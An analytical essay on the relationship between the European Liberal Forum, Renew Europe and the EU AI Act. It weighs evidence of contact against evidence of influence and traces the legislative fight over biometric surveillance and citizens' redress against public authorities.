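# The European Liberal Forum, Renew Europe and the EU AI Act

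## The foundation, the party, the parliamentary group and the AI Act

The European Liberal Forum (ELF) is the political foundation of the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe Party (ALDE Party), a federation of national liberal parties. The party's members of the European Parliament sit with others in Renew Europe, a liberal and centrist group. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, steered the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, through Parliament. The public record shows formal ties and contact between ELF and the liberals who negotiated the law, and agreement on some points of the bill, but it does not show that any provision came from ELF's work.

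Agreement, contact and influence require different evidence. Two groups of liberals may take the same view of facial recognition because they share liberal principles, even if they have never met. A lawmaker's speech at a foundation's conference shows contact but little more. Evidence of influence would be something like an amendment that reuses a foundation's wording, or a lawmaker's own account of changing position after reading a paper.

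### Who belongs, who pays, who votes

A European political party is an alliance, mostly of national parties, that pursues common aims across the Union. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2025/2445* (2025), which sets the current rules, it must either have elected representatives in at least a quarter of the member states or have won at least three per cent of the European election vote in each of at least a quarter of them. A European political foundation is formally affiliated with one such party and "underpins and complements" its objectives through research, training, conferences and cooperation among national think tanks. Each party may have only one foundation, and the two must have separate management, governing bodies and accounts. A parliamentary group, by contrast, consists of members of the European Parliament who sit and negotiate together.

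Of the three organisations, only the parliamentary group, Renew Europe, can vote on a law. The ALDE Party and ELF have no seats in Parliament and cannot table amendments there. They also have no place in the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council (the national governments) and the Commission settle a final text. ELF can only try to persuade the people who vote, table amendments or negotiate.

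Parties and foundations get most of their money from the EU budget, through separate grants. A grant may cover up to 95% of a foundation's eligible costs. The same ceiling applied under the 2014 Regulation, which was in force while Parliament dealt with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *European political parties and foundations* (2026) summarises a resolution in which members of Parliament ask for a ceiling of 100%. The rest of a foundation's income comes from its members, small earnings such as conference fees, and donors, including companies, who may each give up to €18,000 a year.

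The size of the grant ELF can expect depends on the ALDE Party's electoral success. The European Union Regulation splits a tenth of the money for foundations equally among them and distributes the rest according to how many members of Parliament each affiliated party has. ELF therefore has a financial interest in liberals winning seats. But because the formula is fixed, a parliamentary group cannot increase the grant to reward a paper it likes. Groups also may not donate to foundations from their own budgets, and foundations may not fund parties, candidates or elections. According to EPFO's guide *Understanding European party funding*, European parties once drew on the budgets of the parliamentary groups, the Court of Auditors criticised the practice in 2000, and a separate system of public funding followed in 2003.

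### A foundation close to its party

The European Liberal Forum (ELF) is a Belgian non-profit association founded in September 2007. Its members are organisations, including think tanks, educational bodies and national party foundations such as Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation. An older ELF self-description gives 47 members, and the more recent *ELF Partnership* gives 57. In its event notices, ELF acknowledges financial support from the European Parliament but takes sole responsibility for the events.

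The European Liberal Forum (ELF) describes itself as "close to, but independent from, the ALDE Party". Under its current statutes, *Coordination of Articles of Association as of 29 September 2026* (2026), the member organisations elect a board of nine for two years. The party has no vote on the board, but its secretary general sits on it as a non-voting member, and a party representative is invited to the general assembly in an advisory capacity. Every member organisation must adhere to the party's Charter of Values. The statutes also commit ELF to "close working relationships" with the parliamentary group in which the ALDE Party's member parties sit. They postdate the AI Act by two years, so the rules of 2021 to 2024 may have differed in detail, though ELF's older self-description already used the same phrase about being close to but independent from the party.

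Despite the legal separation, ELF's president in 2026, Jan-Christoph Oetjen, is also a member of the European Parliament for the German Free Democrats. The register kept by the Authority for European political parties and foundations (APPF), the EU body that supervises them, lists both the party and the foundation on the Rue d'Idalie in Brussels, the party at number 11 (APPF's *Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe Party*) and the foundation at 11–13 (APPF's *European Liberal Forum*).

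None of this is improper, since a foundation's role under the Regulation is to complement a party's objectives. But a foundation with this task, whose members have signed up to the party's values, can be expected to agree with liberal lawmakers fairly often. A match between an ELF paper and a liberal amendment is therefore weak evidence that either side influenced the other, and disagreement is in some ways more informative.

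### Renew Europe is not the ALDE Party in Parliament

The liberal group in Parliament was called ALDE before 2019, and people still use the names ALDE and Renew Europe loosely. Renew Europe formed in June 2019, when, as Benakis reported for the news site European Interest, the ALDE group joined with Emmanuel Macron's La République en Marche and other parties close to his views. Macron's party did not join the ALDE Party. According to the International Network of Liberal Women (INLW), the ALDE Party had more than 80 members of Parliament in 2019 and Renew Europe had 108. About a quarter of the group therefore came from outside the ALDE Party, to which ELF belongs.

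Tudorache is hard to classify because whether his party belonged to the ALDE Party depends on the date. He entered Parliament in 2019 from PLUS, the party of the former Romanian prime minister Dacian Cioloş, who became Renew Europe's first president. PLUS was allied with another new party, the Save Romania Union (USR). That June the ALDE Party (2019) announced USR and the Swiss Green Liberals as new full members, but not PLUS. PLUS may have been among the four parties that joined at the October congress described in the ALDE Party's *ALDE Congress as it happened* (2019), but its status before it merged with USR remains uncertain.

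After USR and PLUS merged, Tudorache belonged for a while to a national party inside the federation. Delegates of the two parties approved the merger in August 2020 with almost 85% in favour, according to Stiripesurse's *Congress sanctions USR PLUS merger*. When Cioloş won the leadership of the combined party in autumn 2021, the ALDE Party's *Dacian Cioloş MEP elected new leader of USR PLUS* described USR PLUS as the ALDE Party's member in Romania. The Commission had already published its AI proposal by then.

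Cioloş left USR in 2022 and set up a new party, REPER, with Tudorache among its five founders (the Romanian broadcaster Secunda TV, *REPER, noul partid al lui Cioloș, a primit hotărârea definitivă de înființare*). USR stayed in the ALDE Party. *USR's Drula* (Năstase, 2023) described USR as a member weeks before Parliament voted on its own version of the AI Act, and the ALDE Party's *Romania* page lists it as the only Romanian member. A European Parliament (2024) table for that year's elections lists Renew Europe as REPER's group but gives no European party for it.

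Tudorache sat in Renew Europe throughout the AI Act's passage, but his national party was linked to the ALDE Party for only part of it. Judging by his national party, he could be described as an ALDE Party politician in 2021 but not at the final vote in 2024. His own status may have differed from REPER's, because a member of Parliament without an affiliated national party can join a European party directly. ELF's formal tie to the ALDE Party therefore did not automatically extend to the most important liberal in the negotiations.

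### The lawmakers

Parliament handed the AI Act to two committees jointly, so it had two rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position and lead its negotiators. Tudorache held the post for the civil liberties committee and Benifei for the internal market committee. Other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow a bill and negotiate with the rapporteurs, and in a joint procedure a rapporteur's own group sometimes does so too. Svenja Hahn, a German Free Democrat who has been president of the ALDE Party since 2024, was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee. Karen Melchior, a Danish Social Liberal, worked on the bill in the legal affairs committee. Melchior's *AI Act* describes her as Renew's lead negotiator there.

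Hahn's and Melchior's national parties both belong to the ALDE Party, so they are a more promising place than Tudorache to look for a route from ELF into the negotiations through party structures. No liberal could write the text alone, since Benifei had an equal say in the rapporteurs' draft and a majority in Parliament needed votes from other groups.

Tudorache was also well prepared for the bill. In *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, he recalled pushing for a special parliamentary committee on AI, which he then chaired, and pitching for the rapporteur's job once the Commission had made its proposal. He called the committee "a good place to educate ourselves as legislators". Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI*, drawing on a profile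 in MIT Technology Review, traces his interest in AI to 2015 and to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A paper from ELF would have reached someone who already had views and plenty of other advice, which makes a claim of influence harder, though not impossible, to establish.

Tudorache has since left Parliament. According to his speaker biography in *What the Chief Says*, from the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, he is now diplomatic adviser to Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, with responsibility for economic security and technological sovereignty.

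### What the Act does, and when Parliament could change it

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to people's safety and rights. In the CSIS interview, given during the negotiations, Tudorache compared the scheme to a pyramid. The law bans the practices at the tip, such as manipulating people by subliminal techniques. With exceptions for law enforcement, it also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people at a distance, as cameras film them, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. Below the tip are high-risk systems, for instance in recruitment, education or critical infrastructure. The law allows these subject to requirements such as documentation, risk management and human oversight. The high-risk uses are listed in an annex so that the EU can update the list as the technology changes. A smaller third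 tier has transparency requirements; for example, anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Everything else has none of these requirements. Tudorache put this last group at 80 to 90% of all AI, a negotiator's rough estimate given to an American audience worried about overregulation. The final Act kept the pyramid and added separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

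The bill took a little over three years to become law:

- **April 2021:** the Commission publishes its proposal.
- **April 2022:** Tudorache and Benifei present their draft report.
- **June 2023:** Parliament adopts its negotiating position, after a contested vote on facial recognition.
- **December 2023:** the negotiators reach a political agreement in trilogue.
- **March 2024:** Parliament gives its final approval.
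- **August 2024:** the Act enters into force.

An ELF text had its best chance of shaping the bill before April 2022, while the rapporteurs were still drafting. From then until June 2023 it could have influenced amendments, and over the next six months it could have influenced the trilogues, where Parliament's negotiators had to defend the position Parliament had already adopted. Anything published after December 2023 came too late to affect the substance of the original Act, though it may affect how authorities apply the law or later amendments such as the 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI. An early publication date shows only that influence was possible. Showing that a paper reached a negotiator requires a record of contact.

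## Recorded contacts between the forum and liberal lawmakers

ELF influenced the AI Act if a meeting, joint work or a text from ELF caused lawmakers to do something they would not otherwise have done. Four conditions must hold before anyone can reasonably claim this. The lawmakers must have received an ELF text or met with ELF before they fixed their position. The text or meeting must have contained something they did not already believe. Their position must then have moved towards it, and no other cause must explain the move better. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the negotiators also heard from companies, civil rights groups, national governments and other political groups, several of which might have wanted the same amendment for different reasons.

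Someone who has worked in a political foundation might object that foundations seldom operate this way. They train young politicians, bring people together and make certain ideas familiar, and a lawmaker who absorbs one may not remember where it came from. Much of the European Liberal Forum's activity fits this description. *ELF report 2022* lists academies for young liberals, communication workshops, podcasts and a booklet on digital policy from LYMEC, the European liberal youth organisation.

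The four conditions will miss some real but diffuse influence, though this should leave traces too. If ideas spread through ELF, politicians who spent years in its circles should sound more like its papers than Renew members from outside the ALDE Party do. Distinctive arguments should also appear in ELF's texts before liberals use them in Parliament. Interviews with parliamentary assistants, who do much of the drafting, could help. Without such evidence, every agreement would count as influence, and the claim could not be disproved.

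### What Renew Europe already believed in 2020

Renew Europe had a position on AI in February 2020, fourteen months before the Commission proposed the Act. The group argued in its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that European rules were needed because differing national laws would be an obstacle. It wanted investment, data infrastructure, research and ethical norms at European level. It also wanted legislation where necessary, starting with binding measures against practices that could undermine fundamental rights. Tudorache, one of four members quoted in the announcement, asked for a "future-proof, staged and differentiated approach to regulation". The group planned to present the paper to Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, the commissioners in charge of digital policy.

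Eight days later the same four members published a more detailed op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence*, on the ALDE Party's website (Ansip, Beer and colleagues, 2020). It called for common standards, with further legislation based on risk and specific requirements for particular sectors. The members wanted the public to know how algorithms learn and function, and the Commission to deal with biased data that leads to discrimination. Producers and operators would have to anticipate misuse of their technology, including after a cyberattack. For industry, the members proposed the free flow of non-personal data and new ways to finance start-ups.

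Ansip and colleagues were undecided about live facial recognition, writing that Europeans must "carefully assess" whether scanning crowds to identify people in real time was compatible with their values. They did not mention regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision.

The group already supported risk-based regulation before the Commission's proposal, so ELF can hardly have persuaded it to do so afterwards. ELF could more plausibly have influenced the group's positions on facial recognition and sandboxes. The op-ed left the question of facial recognition open and did not address sandboxes, though the group's full position paper may have gone further.

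The group's general position seems to have stayed the same in the meantime. Renew Europe (2021) reposted the paper in March 2021 with the same summary. When the Commission published its proposal a month later, Renew Europe responded with *Artificial intelligence in Europe transparency and accountability to citizens* (2021), which repeated the 2020 formula of "trustworthy, ethically responsible and technically robust AI" and noted that Renew had been the first group in Parliament to publish a comprehensive position.

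ELF was using similar language at the time. Its volume *Human-Centred AI in the EU* (Larsson, Ingram Bogusz and Andersson Schwarz, 2020) has "trustworthiness" in its subtitle. But the Commission's own expert group had issued guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and many others in Brussels had picked up the term. The fourth condition is meant to identify common causes of this kind.

### Position papers that carry both names

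The closest thing to a joint text on AI is *A Liberal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence in Europe and Beyond*, the second of the "Renew Europe Position Papers", a series that the European Liberal Forum lists among its publications. The first four papers appeared in 2021 and covered migration, AI, health and relations with the United States. *A Liberal Blueprint* came out before Tudorache and Benifei presented their draft report in April 2022, so it could have influenced that report.

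The group's staff probably wrote the papers in this series for ELF to publish, although the series title might suggest that ELF was advising the group. ELF's report for 2022 credits all eight papers that it lists from that year's series to the "Renew Europe Secretariat". The 2021 papers may have had a different arrangement, but ELF's summary of the one on health refers to lessons that Renew Europe itself can draw from the pandemic. If the AI paper also came from the group's staff, ELF published a position that the group had already reached. That would be good evidence that the two cooperated and, since ELF was willing to publish the text, that they agreed to some extent, but it would not be evidence that ELF changed the group's mind.

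According to ELF's summary, the AI paper calls for technology that is centred on people, does not replace their autonomy or take away their freedom, and serves the common good. Nearly everyone involved in the AI Act could have agreed with these aims. The series had reached number 14 by March 2023. No other title in it is about AI, though two of the 2022 papers deal with the related subjects of children's online safety and disinformation.

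### What counts as an ELF position

ELF has also published work on AI by outside authors. *A Creative European Approach to Digital Intelligence* (2021), by Erich Prem, carries a notice that the views in it "are those of the author(s) alone" and do not necessarily reflect those of ELF. The same notice appears in a 2023 book that ELF published with its Slovenian member Zavod 14, to which Hodžić (2023, *Towards emerging technologies and e-government*) contributed a chapter on Croatia. Of the ELF texts, Benjamin Jan's policy paper *Enhancing the Commission's AI Act Proposal* (2022) deals most directly with the bill. If a lawmaker took up one of Jan's ideas, an ELF publication would have had influence, even if ELF itself had never endorsed the idea.

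Collective texts come somewhat closer to representing the view of the whole organisation. For *Liberal White Book* (Nestoras, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2021), ELF gathered more than 200 experts, politicians and others and compiled their conclusions in eight chapters, one of them on digitalisation. Two Renew members, Hilde Vautmans and Guy Verhofstadt, took part in the launch. But the book presents policy options as scenarios for 2030, so it is hard to extract a position on any particular clause of the AI Act.

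ELF sometimes takes a position in its own name, and the best example concerns EU enlargement. In 2022 it published a policy paper by Maria Alesina on "staged integration", the idea that candidate countries should join the Union in phases. According to the European Liberal Forum's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), ELF then promoted the idea in a series of presentations to Renew Europe and on a tour of the Western Balkans, and proposed it as an amendment to the ALDE Party's election manifesto. ELF reports that the party fully adopted this amendment and another on EU treaty reform, and partly adopted three more, on media freedom, civil society, and strategic autonomy and defence.

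Someone claiming that ELF influenced the AI Act would want evidence like that in the enlargement case, which includes a dated text, a record that it reached the politicians, and a change that ELF says followed. Even that change may have had other causes, such as the revival of enlargement after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a party manifesto is much easier to amend than a European law. ELF tracks and advertises its successes, but its annual report contains no comparable claim about AI. The report covers only 2023, so this is weak evidence that there was nothing to claim.

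### Lawmakers on the board

Some of the people who might have carried ELF's ideas into Parliament also ran ELF. The most important was Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee. The accounts in Grant Thornton's *Independent auditor's report on the financial year ended 31 December 2021* list Hahn as an ELF board member from 25 September 2020 to 24 September 2022. That term began before the Commission's proposal and ended five months after the rapporteurs' draft, so it covered most of the period when new ideas could most easily have entered the bill.

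Vautmans sat on the same board of seven and later became ELF's president. Four of the nine people on the next board, elected in autumn 2022, were members of the European Parliament: Vautmans, Catharina Rinzema, Katalin Cseh and Jan-Christoph Oetjen. Oetjen was then first vice-president and has since become president.

Hahn's seat on the board is better evidence of contact than any conference appearance, because it lasted two years and involved responsibility for the organisation. Hahn therefore probably knew at least of ELF's work on AI. But board members can also shape a foundation, and a liberal politician with firm views on technology may well have brought them to ELF. ELF was also trying to follow the politicians' lead. Its executive director, Alva Finn, wrote in the annual report that ELF's projects had become "more aligned with priorities of ALDE and Renew Group". So where an ELF paper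 and a liberal amendment from this period match, the shared idea may have come from the lawmakers. The Act was already law by the time ELF published *Designing Europe's Future* (2025), a study with a foreword by Hahn.

### Meetings on AI and technology

ELF's meetings on AI and related technology since 2023 range from small discussions in Parliament to public conferences.

| Date | Meeting | Lawmakers on record | Subject |
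|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Dialogue in Parliament (European Liberal Forum) | Svenja Hahn and Sandro Gozi, as hosts | Europe's "digital strategic autonomy", meaning less dependence on foreign technology |
| 2023, probably June | Dialogue in Parliament (European Liberal Forum) | Alin Mituța, as host | Telecoms networks and the laws that govern them |
| November 2023 | Techno-Politics Forum (European Liberal Forum) | Unnamed politicians | Clean energy, connectivity and AI |
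| Probably 2024 | "The Era of AI", in Parliament (European Liberal Forum, with Renew Europe's support) | Renew members and their assistants, as invited participants | Using AI in parliamentary work; the EU's role in advancing AI |
| 26 April 2025 | Discussion in Prague (European Liberal Forum and LYMEC) | Not established | AI and disinformation in recent elections |
| 11–12 March 2026 | Digital forum in Bucharest (European Liberal Forum and its Romanian member ILD) | No member of the European Parliament identified; a Romanian minister listed provisionally | AI in cybersecurity, the economy, education and energy |

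The two dialogues of 2023 each had around two dozen participants from the European institutions, associations, civil society and the technology and telecoms industries. Meetings of that size would have been a good opportunity to press a point on Hahn, but their announced subject was wider than the AI Act. Of the public events, the Techno-Politics Forum had the most suggestive timing, as it took place in November 2023, during the trilogues and a few weeks before agreement. ELF's *It is time to reboot the EU's operating system!* describes the series as a bridge between the technology industry, academia and policymakers. But Parliament had fixed its position long before November, and there is no record that any negotiator changed course because of the conference.

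The event "The Era of AI" is the clearest example of ELF and Renew Europe working together on AI. The ticket page, the European Liberal Forum's *The Era of AI*, advertised a session for members and assistants who wanted to learn to use AI in their jobs. The morning began with advice on using AI tools in legislative work. The programme included representatives of Google and of GoVocal, which spoke about participatory democracy. Participants then moved between expert tables on healthcare, sustainability, democracy and human rights. The programme has no date, but Finn, whose first year as executive director was 2023, gave the introduction, and the organisers looked ahead to the EU's role "over the next mandate". This suggests the event took place in 2024, the year of the European elections. If so, the negotiators had probably already settled the substance of the Act. The discussions were held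 under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so even a decisive conversation would have left little public record.

A web search found no ELF event or text featuring Tudorache. ELF's annual report for 2023, the year he helped lead Parliament's side of the trilogues, names Hahn, Gozi and Mituța as hosts but does not mention him. He may still have had contact with ELF, since many political meetings go unrecorded and the search did not systematically cover ELF's archive or press coverage from 2020 to 2024. The closest thing to a documented link is the 2021 AI paper, which ELF published in a series named after Tudorache's group. He had been one of those who spoke for the group on AI the year before, but whether he contributed to the paper is unknown.

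### Corporate partners and donations

Some of ELF's money comes from companies with a direct interest in technology law. Its 2023 annual report lists six corporate partners: Google Belgium, Vodafone Belgium, Airbus, the European Fuel Manufacturers Association, and European subsidiaries of AT&T and the wireless technology company InterDigital. Google develops general-purpose AI models, which the final Act regulates.

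ELF received €73,253 in donations in 2023, about 2.5% of its revenue of €2.88 million, while the European Parliament's grant supplied 90%. A company that gave the legal maximum of €18,000 would have covered about 0.6% of the budget. ELF seems unlikely to rewrite its research for such a small sum.

Access is a more serious concern. A company that supports ELF gets to know an organisation whose board includes members of Parliament and that invites lawmakers and their staff to meet industry. Google was a partner in 2023 and had a speaker at "The Era of AI". Technology companies without such a tie, or civil rights groups without the money, might reasonably ask whether ELF would have invited them too. There is no evidence, however, that Google's support bought its place on the programme, or that its speaker discussed the AI Act.

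On its page for prospective partners, *Are you company or business stakeholder, interested in supporting independent research?*, ELF says that it takes industry's views into account but that its research is "fully independent and unbiased" by donations. It publishes its financial reports, vets its donors and refuses money from private entities based outside the EU. The last rule is less restrictive than it sounds, since Google and AT&T could take part through their Belgian companies. ELF also tells businesses on this page about its "close ties to decision-makers", which is natural to mention to donors but is also why donations to ELF deserve attention.

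The official register of donations is of limited use for checking these claims. European Democracy Consulting's *Examining donations ahead of European elections*, which analyses the six months before the 2024 vote, points out that the published records omit the dates of donations. They therefore cannot show whether a company gave money shortly before or after one of its staff spoke at an ELF event.

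## Biometric surveillance and redress against public authorities

A border gate checks a traveller's face against the photograph in their passport. The AI Act calls this one-to-one comparison biometric verification and allows it. Police looking for someone in a crowd need a system that compares every passing face with a database. Article 3 of the final Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

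The difference affects the number of mistakes as well as people's privacy. A gate that wrongly rejects a traveller sends one person to a border guard. If a live system wrongly matched one face in 10,000, it would produce about ten false alerts a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers, and police might stop ten people who had done nothing.

Identification is "real-time" if the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. Short delays still count as real time, so police cannot avoid the rules by waiting briefly. Any other remote identification, such as a search of last week's recordings, is retrospective, which the Act calls "post". The final Act bans real-time identification only for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. It classes retrospective identification as a high-risk use and allows it under conditions.

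### From reluctance to a ban

Renew's leading members on digital policy had left live facial recognition open in 2020, and the rapporteurs' draft of April 2022 did not settle it either. IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*, citing Euractiv, listed biometric recognition among the issues that Tudorache and Benifei still had to resolve. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained in *A milestone in the AI Act negotiations* that the draft left the Commission's ban "as limited as before". But EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, predicted in *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* that Parliament would adopt a stronger position, because Benifei and many of the shadow rapporteurs already supported a full ban.

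Tudorache did not yet support a ban. Earlier in 2022 he had argued that facial recognition had a legitimate role in police work, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. By September he had changed his position. He told Politico that exemptions for the police would mean "very difficult control and accountability", and that a majority of Renew now wanted a ban. His group's support for a ban may have mattered as much as his concern about accountability, since a rapporteur who negotiates against his own group will struggle to deliver its votes.

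Neither reason involves ELF. Digital rights groups have a better documented connection to the liberals on this subject. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* describes a meeting in Parliament before the June 2023 vote. Twenty organisations from a coalition of 76 pressed negotiators there for a strong ban. Hahn and Melchior spoke at the meeting. Hahn warned that governments wanted these tools for "good causes" and asked the campaigners to put pressure on their own governments at home.

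The meeting is evidence that Hahn and the campaigners were in contact and agreed, but not that the campaigners had changed her mind. She also pointed out that Germany was the only government against biometric surveillance, because of its coalition agreement. Her own party, the Free Democrats, belonged to that coalition, so the agreement could explain her position without any influence from campaigners or a political foundation in Brussels.

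Some Renew members still had doubts about the proposed bans in the spring of 2023. Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears*, citing EUobserver, listed liberals and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) among those unhappy with some of them. Tudorache said he would be holding his breath "until the last second" before the committee vote on 11 May.

### The vote of June 2023

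The committees rejected the EPP's attempt to let police use live identification in exceptional cases. As a concession to the EPP, the groups agreed that police could use retrospective identification if a court authorised it, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*. The EPP then surprised the other groups by tabling its exceptions again for the full Parliament's vote.

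The European People's Party (EPP) amendment would have allowed live identification to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects wanted under a European arrest warrant. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) report in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that Parliament kept the full ban by 335 votes to 235. Parliament also rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP recital (part of a law's explanatory preamble) stating that the safety benefits could outweigh the risks. It then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

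How individual Renew members voted on the exceptions is unclear. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists the day's amendments without results, but group sizes allow a rough estimate. The Socialists, the Greens and the Left together had 249 members in March 2024, according to the figures in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and probably about as many nine months earlier. Even if all of them voted for the full ban, more than 80 of the 335 votes must have come from elsewhere. Renew, with 102 members, is the most likely source, though some may have come from the right, where Rob Rooken of the European Conservatives and Reformists also favoured an ambitious ban.

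This estimate fits reporting from the time. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric* reports that Renew sided with the Socialists, Greens and Left against the EPP. Tudorache presented the result as a balance, because police could still identify people from recordings after a serious crime. Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023) likewise describes a ban on real-time identification and a ban on retrospective identification except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's authorisation.

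### The exceptions in the final Act

Parliament's negotiators gave up much of this in the trilogues. Article 5 of the final Act lets police use real-time identification for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to locate or identify suspects in certain crimes. These crimes must be on a fixed list, which includes murder and rape, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

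Each member state must first pass a law to permit such uses, and may choose to permit none of them. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they may register it later. They also need authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In urgent cases they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data. Nobody may take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

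The Act's rules on identifying people from recordings are looser than Parliament wanted. Police who use retrospective identification to search for a particular suspect must seek authorisation within 48 hours, and an administrative authority can grant it. They do not need authorisation to first identify a suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. The Act still forbids untargeted use with no connection to a crime.

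The argument over these exceptions is partly about missing children. Šárka Shoup's chapter "We Do Not Want Big Brother in the EU", published by ELF and Zavod 14 in Aristovnik, Ravšelj and Tomaževič's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), collects the reactions of Czech MEPs. Michaela Šojdrová, a Christian Democrat, said that the EU registers more than 250,000 missing children a year and argued against "blindly" banning a technology that could help find them. Marcel Kolaja of the Pirates objected that the Act had "explicitly legalised" an Orwellian tool. Shoup's references include a European Civic Forum critique whose title calls the Act "packed with loopholes".

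Court authorisation partly answers Kolaja's objection, because it should stop police from scanning crowds at will. It does less to limit the equipment itself. Police can only search a station within an hour of an abduction if the cameras, software and database are already in place, and a later government could change the law to allow more uses for them. Hahn made a similar argument at the meeting with campaigners, saying that no one could take democracy inside the EU for granted. The choice between these exceptions and a full ban therefore depends on how far one trusts courts and legislatures to keep the limits in place.

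Liberal criticism of the final compromise is harder to find. In March 2024, Renew voted for the Act by 80 to 2, with 7 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu lists the Swedish liberal Abir Al-Sahlani among those against. The record does not include reasons, so these votes may have had nothing to do with surveillance. Renew Europe's *AI Act Parliament approves landmark deal for worlds first horizontal AI laws* (2024) said the group had worked "relentlessly" to protect fundamental rights.

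Melchior's two accounts show how far expectations had moved. After the 2023 vote, Melchior celebrated "a full ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance" and said it closed the Commission's loopholes. Writing about the final Act, Melchior again said that lawmakers had closed the loopholes, but now meant that police needed a mandate and could not track everyone indiscriminately. The second claim is defensible, although the Commission's proposal had also required authorisation and contained similar exceptions.

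### A search for an abducted child

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have allowed police to scan a railway station's cameras live for an abducted child's face, because searches for missing children were among the exceptions to its ban on such scanning. Police would have needed a national law permitting the scan and authorisation from a court or independent authority, though in an emergency they could have obtained the authorisation afterwards.

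Parliament's 2023 text would have forbidden the scan, but police could have used facial recognition on recordings from the station, though perhaps not in every case. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which contains the adopted amendments, allows such searches only in connection with serious crimes listed in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That list includes trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children, but not abduction itself. If one parent had taken the child from the other, police might have had to search the footage without facial recognition. The EPP's complaint was stronger on this point than its opponents acknowledged.

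The final Act permits the live scan again, provided the country has passed the necessary law. Police must limit the search in time and place, and may use the system only to confirm the identity of the child they are looking for. To do that, the system must still check other travellers' faces. Because each government decides whether to allow such searches, police may be able to run one that would be illegal just across the border.

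Shoup would allow it too. In her chapter she calls these systems "crucial" for finding missing or abducted children, and explains that member states had pushed for the exceptions out of practical necessity. She says cameras will not follow ordinary citizens, which fairly describes the rules' purpose but omits that bystanders are scanned too. She also confuses verification with identification when discussing airports. She first says, correctly, that border gates are generally permissible, then that "these systems" operate only when there is a suspicion of terrorism or serious crime and a court has intervened. That second condition applies to live searches of a crowd, not to gates, which check every traveller who uses them.

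Shoup's conclusion is more critical than the passage on exceptions suggests. She writes that the Act protects people from some of the harm AI can do, but still has serious gaps and fails to secure human rights, above all for marginalised groups. The chapter therefore cautiously supports the compromise that most of Renew voted for, but not the full ban that Parliament had demanded a year earlier.

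In the quoted passage, the liberal Dita Charanzová said she wanted the Act to promote innovation while making AI safe enough for citizens, and gave the labelling of AI-generated content as an example. She did not mention facial recognition there.

Shoup wrote her chapter after the Act had entered into force, so it cannot have influenced Article 5. ELF may have published something on facial recognition earlier, which would be more likely to have influenced the article. The ELF paper on the bill that appeared shortly before the rapporteurs' draft did not ask for a wider ban. It welcomed the Commission's prohibitions in one sentence, then discussed a different problem.

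### What Policy Paper 10 asked for

*Enhancing the Commission's AI Act Proposal* (Jan, 2022), ELF's Policy Paper 10, addresses how people can defend themselves when a public authority uses AI to make a decision about them. It starts from two rights in EU law. The right to good administration obliges an authority to hear people and give reasons for its decisions, and the right to an effective remedy lets them challenge those decisions in court. An opaque system can undermine both, because an official who cannot explain a decision cannot give proper reasons for it, and without reasons neither the citizen nor a judge can tell whether it was lawful.

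The Commission had proposed duties that developers and users must meet before they deploy a high-risk system. Jan thought these useful, since records and documentation can help someone build a case, but not sufficient, and he wanted safeguards people could use after a decision went against them. He also worried about small businesses. In his example, an authority's automated system wrongly refuses to let a small firm from another member state sell its product, and the firm lacks the time and money to contest the refusal.

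Parliament and the final Act adopted some of his proposals, at least in part.

| Jan's proposal | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Treat more public-sector systems as high-risk, for example in taxation | Extends the entry on public benefits and services; no general entry for tax | Extends that entry less far; no general entry for tax |
| Protect businesses, especially small ones | Gives the right to complain to individuals and groups of individuals | Lets companies complain; leaves unclear whether they can demand an explanation |
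| Create an emergency procedure to extend the high-risk list at anyone's request | No such procedure | No such procedure; the Commission can amend the list |
| Require authorities to give reasons and a fair hearing | Right to an explanation, including the main parameters and input data; no hearing | Article 86: right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements; no hearing |
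| Give people an explicit right of redress against non-compliant systems | Right to take the supervisory authority to court | No new individual right to go to court |
| Let people complain to a national supervisory authority | Yes, and the authority must report the outcome | Article 85: complaints to the market surveillance authority, with no express duty to report the outcome |
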